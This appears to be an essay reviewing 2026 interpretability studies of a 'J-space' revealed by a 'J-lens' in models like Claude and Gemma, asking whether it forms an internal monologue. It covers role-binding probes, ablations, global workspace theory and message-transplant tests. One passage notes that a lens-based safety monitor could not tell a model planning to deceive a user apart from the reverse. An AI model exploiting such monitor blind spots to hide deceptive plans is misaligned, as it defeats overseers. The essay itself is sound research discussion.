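"The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts but report different events. To tell them apart, a model has to bind each person to a role. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the J-space contains this information, using 2,400 sentences about pairs such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student. The sentences varied in word order and grammar so that position alone couldn't reveal the roles.

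They trained linear probes to tell whether a person performed the action or received it, a task where chance accuracy is 50%. They trained one probe on the full residual stream and another on only its J-space component, which they built from up to 16 J-lens vectors. As a control, they used an equally large random set of directions.

| What the probe read at the end of the sentence | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
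|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The models clearly have information about who did what, but hardly any of it is readable from the J-space. More flexible probes didn't change this. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that a safety monitor based on the lens couldn't distinguish a model planning to deceive a user from a user planning to deceive the model.

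The experiment has some weaknesses. Probes trained on some pairs of people and tested on another scored below chance at the end of the sentence, even with the full residual stream, so the high scores may not reflect a general representation of roles. The strongest J-lens words for these sentences included "noun" and "Passive", which suggests that the models were representing the grammar more than the event. The probes also read activity at the sentence, apparently before the model reached the question about roles. Gurnee and colleagues found that some information enters the J-space only when a task requires it, so this design could miss such information.

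The ablation results varied more across models. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing ten J-space directions at the person's name cut accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%. The model could still identify which person matched a professional description, and removing random directions did almost no damage specific to binding. The J-space therefore contributes to binding in this model, although a probe can barely read roles from it. The other two models showed no damage that was clearly specific to binding. Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by steering, but a preliminary check of their editing method failed in all three models, so we can conclude little from the lack of an effect.

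So far, the J-lens hasn't revealed the difference between a thought about a doctor treating a nurse and one about a nurse treating a doctor. Someone could defend the term by noting that people's inner speech is often abbreviated too, but even abbreviated thoughts about these two situations differ.

### Can a monologue fit into one forward pass?

Human thought continues when nothing prompts it, because signals circulate through loops in the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) regard the near absence of such self-sustaining activity in transformers, which only react to input, as a key difference from the human brain.

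They also give two reasons why the difference may be smaller than it looks. Layers run one after another, so depth can play the role of time in the brain. When a model writes, each new token leads to another pass, which connects the model's present states to earlier ones.

The second reason gives less support to the idea of a *silent* monologue, because the loop runs through text that the model has written. Dehaene and Naccache mention that a model left to talk to itself produces a stream of words, and that ablating the J-space disrupts it, but that stream is output, like a chain of thought.

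They prompted a more relevant experiment, in which the model saw sequences whose first word determined the last. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river", but the number of words in between varied. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. The J-space may therefore help a model connect events across a stretch of text, which a monologue longer than one forward pass would require.

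Models that loop their layers could run longer silent chains, but the lens might not work in them. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to such models and argues that when it fails, its failure is informative about the architecture, because the lens is derived from the model's own behaviour rather than trained to predict the output.

An ordinary model lacks recurrence, which limits how long a series of steps can be, but its depth still allows a short one, such as 21, 42 and 49. Whether three steps are enough for a "monologue" is partly a matter of taste.

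### What happens outside the J-space

Most of Claude's activity lies outside the J-space, but this alone is a weak objection to the term "internal monologue". Most of what a human brain does is also inaccessible to the person, and that doesn't imply that people lack inner speech.

The kind of content the J-space leaves out is more important than the amount. Claude seems to add 4 and 17 outside it, so the readout contains the total, 21, but not how Claude reached it. If this is a monologue, it includes results but leaves out most of the computation behind them. Dehaene and Naccache see a parallel with people, who often explain their actions without access to the real causes.

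### One stream or many separate mechanisms

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the global workspace theory that inspired the J-space study, and they call the finding a landmark. They see close functional parallels with the human workspace because in both, the contents are reportable, limited in number and available to many processes, while routine processing happens elsewhere.

Besides recurrence, Dehaene and Naccache's main reservation concerns ignition. In people, a stimulus just strong enough to notice tends either to enter awareness fully or to fade, with little in between. In their first draft, they objected that Gurnee and colleagues hadn't shown this in Claude. Anthropic then ran further tests with ambiguous input and found that early layers represented the ambiguity, while the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache consider this partial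 evidence. They would still like to see a test that gradually strengthens a stimulus, for instance by raising an image's contrast, and checks whether the J-space switches on suddenly.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long are more concerned with whether the contents belong together. Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report and reasoning.
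- **Privileged stream:** these representations form a unified whole, for example because shared mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has.
- **Global workspace:** the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them.

A monologue would require at least that the model's accessible concepts interact with each other. But the J-lens would list concepts from two groups even if one group was accessible because it helps with arithmetic, the other because it helps with creative writing, and the two hardly interacted.

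Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence for the first claim strong and find three signs of the second. The first sign is that only a limited number of J-lens vectors are active at once, but the lens may miss concepts without a token, so the true number could be higher. The second is that earlier states influence later ones in sums and two-step questions, though this doesn't show that the whole current state shapes what comes next. The third is that some attention heads copy J-space vectors more faithfully than other vectors, but this result is an average, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. They also point out that the J-lens selects directions with large effects on later output, which could explain why J-space patterns are so influential even if they have little else in common.

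The two commentaries also disagree about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache hold that conscious information is simply information that is available in this way, while Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain whether any language model has experiences. This disagreement doesn't determine whether "monologue" is the right word, because a series of reportable states could exist with or without experience.

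### Results that would decide the question

The third sense of "internal monologue" is a series of word-like states that the model can report and use. Ablation alone can't show that the model uses them. He and Wu (2026) point out in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that cutting a channel shows only that information passes through it. The receiving part of the model might combine that information with its own knowledge, or it might pass on an answer computed elsewhere.

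Their solution is to transplant a message from another input so that each possibility predicts a different answer. Suppose that in the original input, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the other input, Bill has the football in the kitchen. After the transplant, the model has to give the football's location. If it ignores the message, it will output "room". If it passes on the other input's answer, it will output "kitchen". If it takes "Bill" from the message and looks up where Bill is in the original input, it will output "hospital".

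He and Wu built a small language model whose parts can communicate only through a workspace, and it gave the combined answer in 97% of cases. Two other workspace models differed only in their training data. One combined information and the other passed answers on, but the two could not be distinguished by accuracy or ablation.

Claude has already passed a similar test in arithmetic. When researchers replaced 21 with 63, the answer changed to 133, so the model combined the new value with the remaining operations in the prompt.

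Reporting a *series* is a harder requirement, and no published experiment appears to test it directly. Researchers could test it with the same sum by replacing 42 with 63, which makes the model answer 70, and then asking which numbers the model had passed through. Its silent steps would now be 21, 63 and 70, but a model that reworked the sum from the prompt would say 21, 42 and 49. An answer of 21, 63 and 70 would be strong evidence for a monologue in this sense, because doubling 21 doesn't give 63 and the model could hardly have reached that list by redoing the sum. If models kept giving the steps implied by the prompt whatever the researchers changed, they would have silent steps that they use but can't report as a series.

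Researchers could test binding in a similar way by repeating the doctor and nurse experiment with the question before the sentence, so that the roles are already relevant when the model processes the sentence. If the roles then became readable from the J-space, and swapping them there reversed the model's answer, the J-space would contain more than a list. If the roles were still absent from the J-space, "monologue" would be the wrong word for what the J-lens finds, although a better lens might find a monologue elsewhere in the model.
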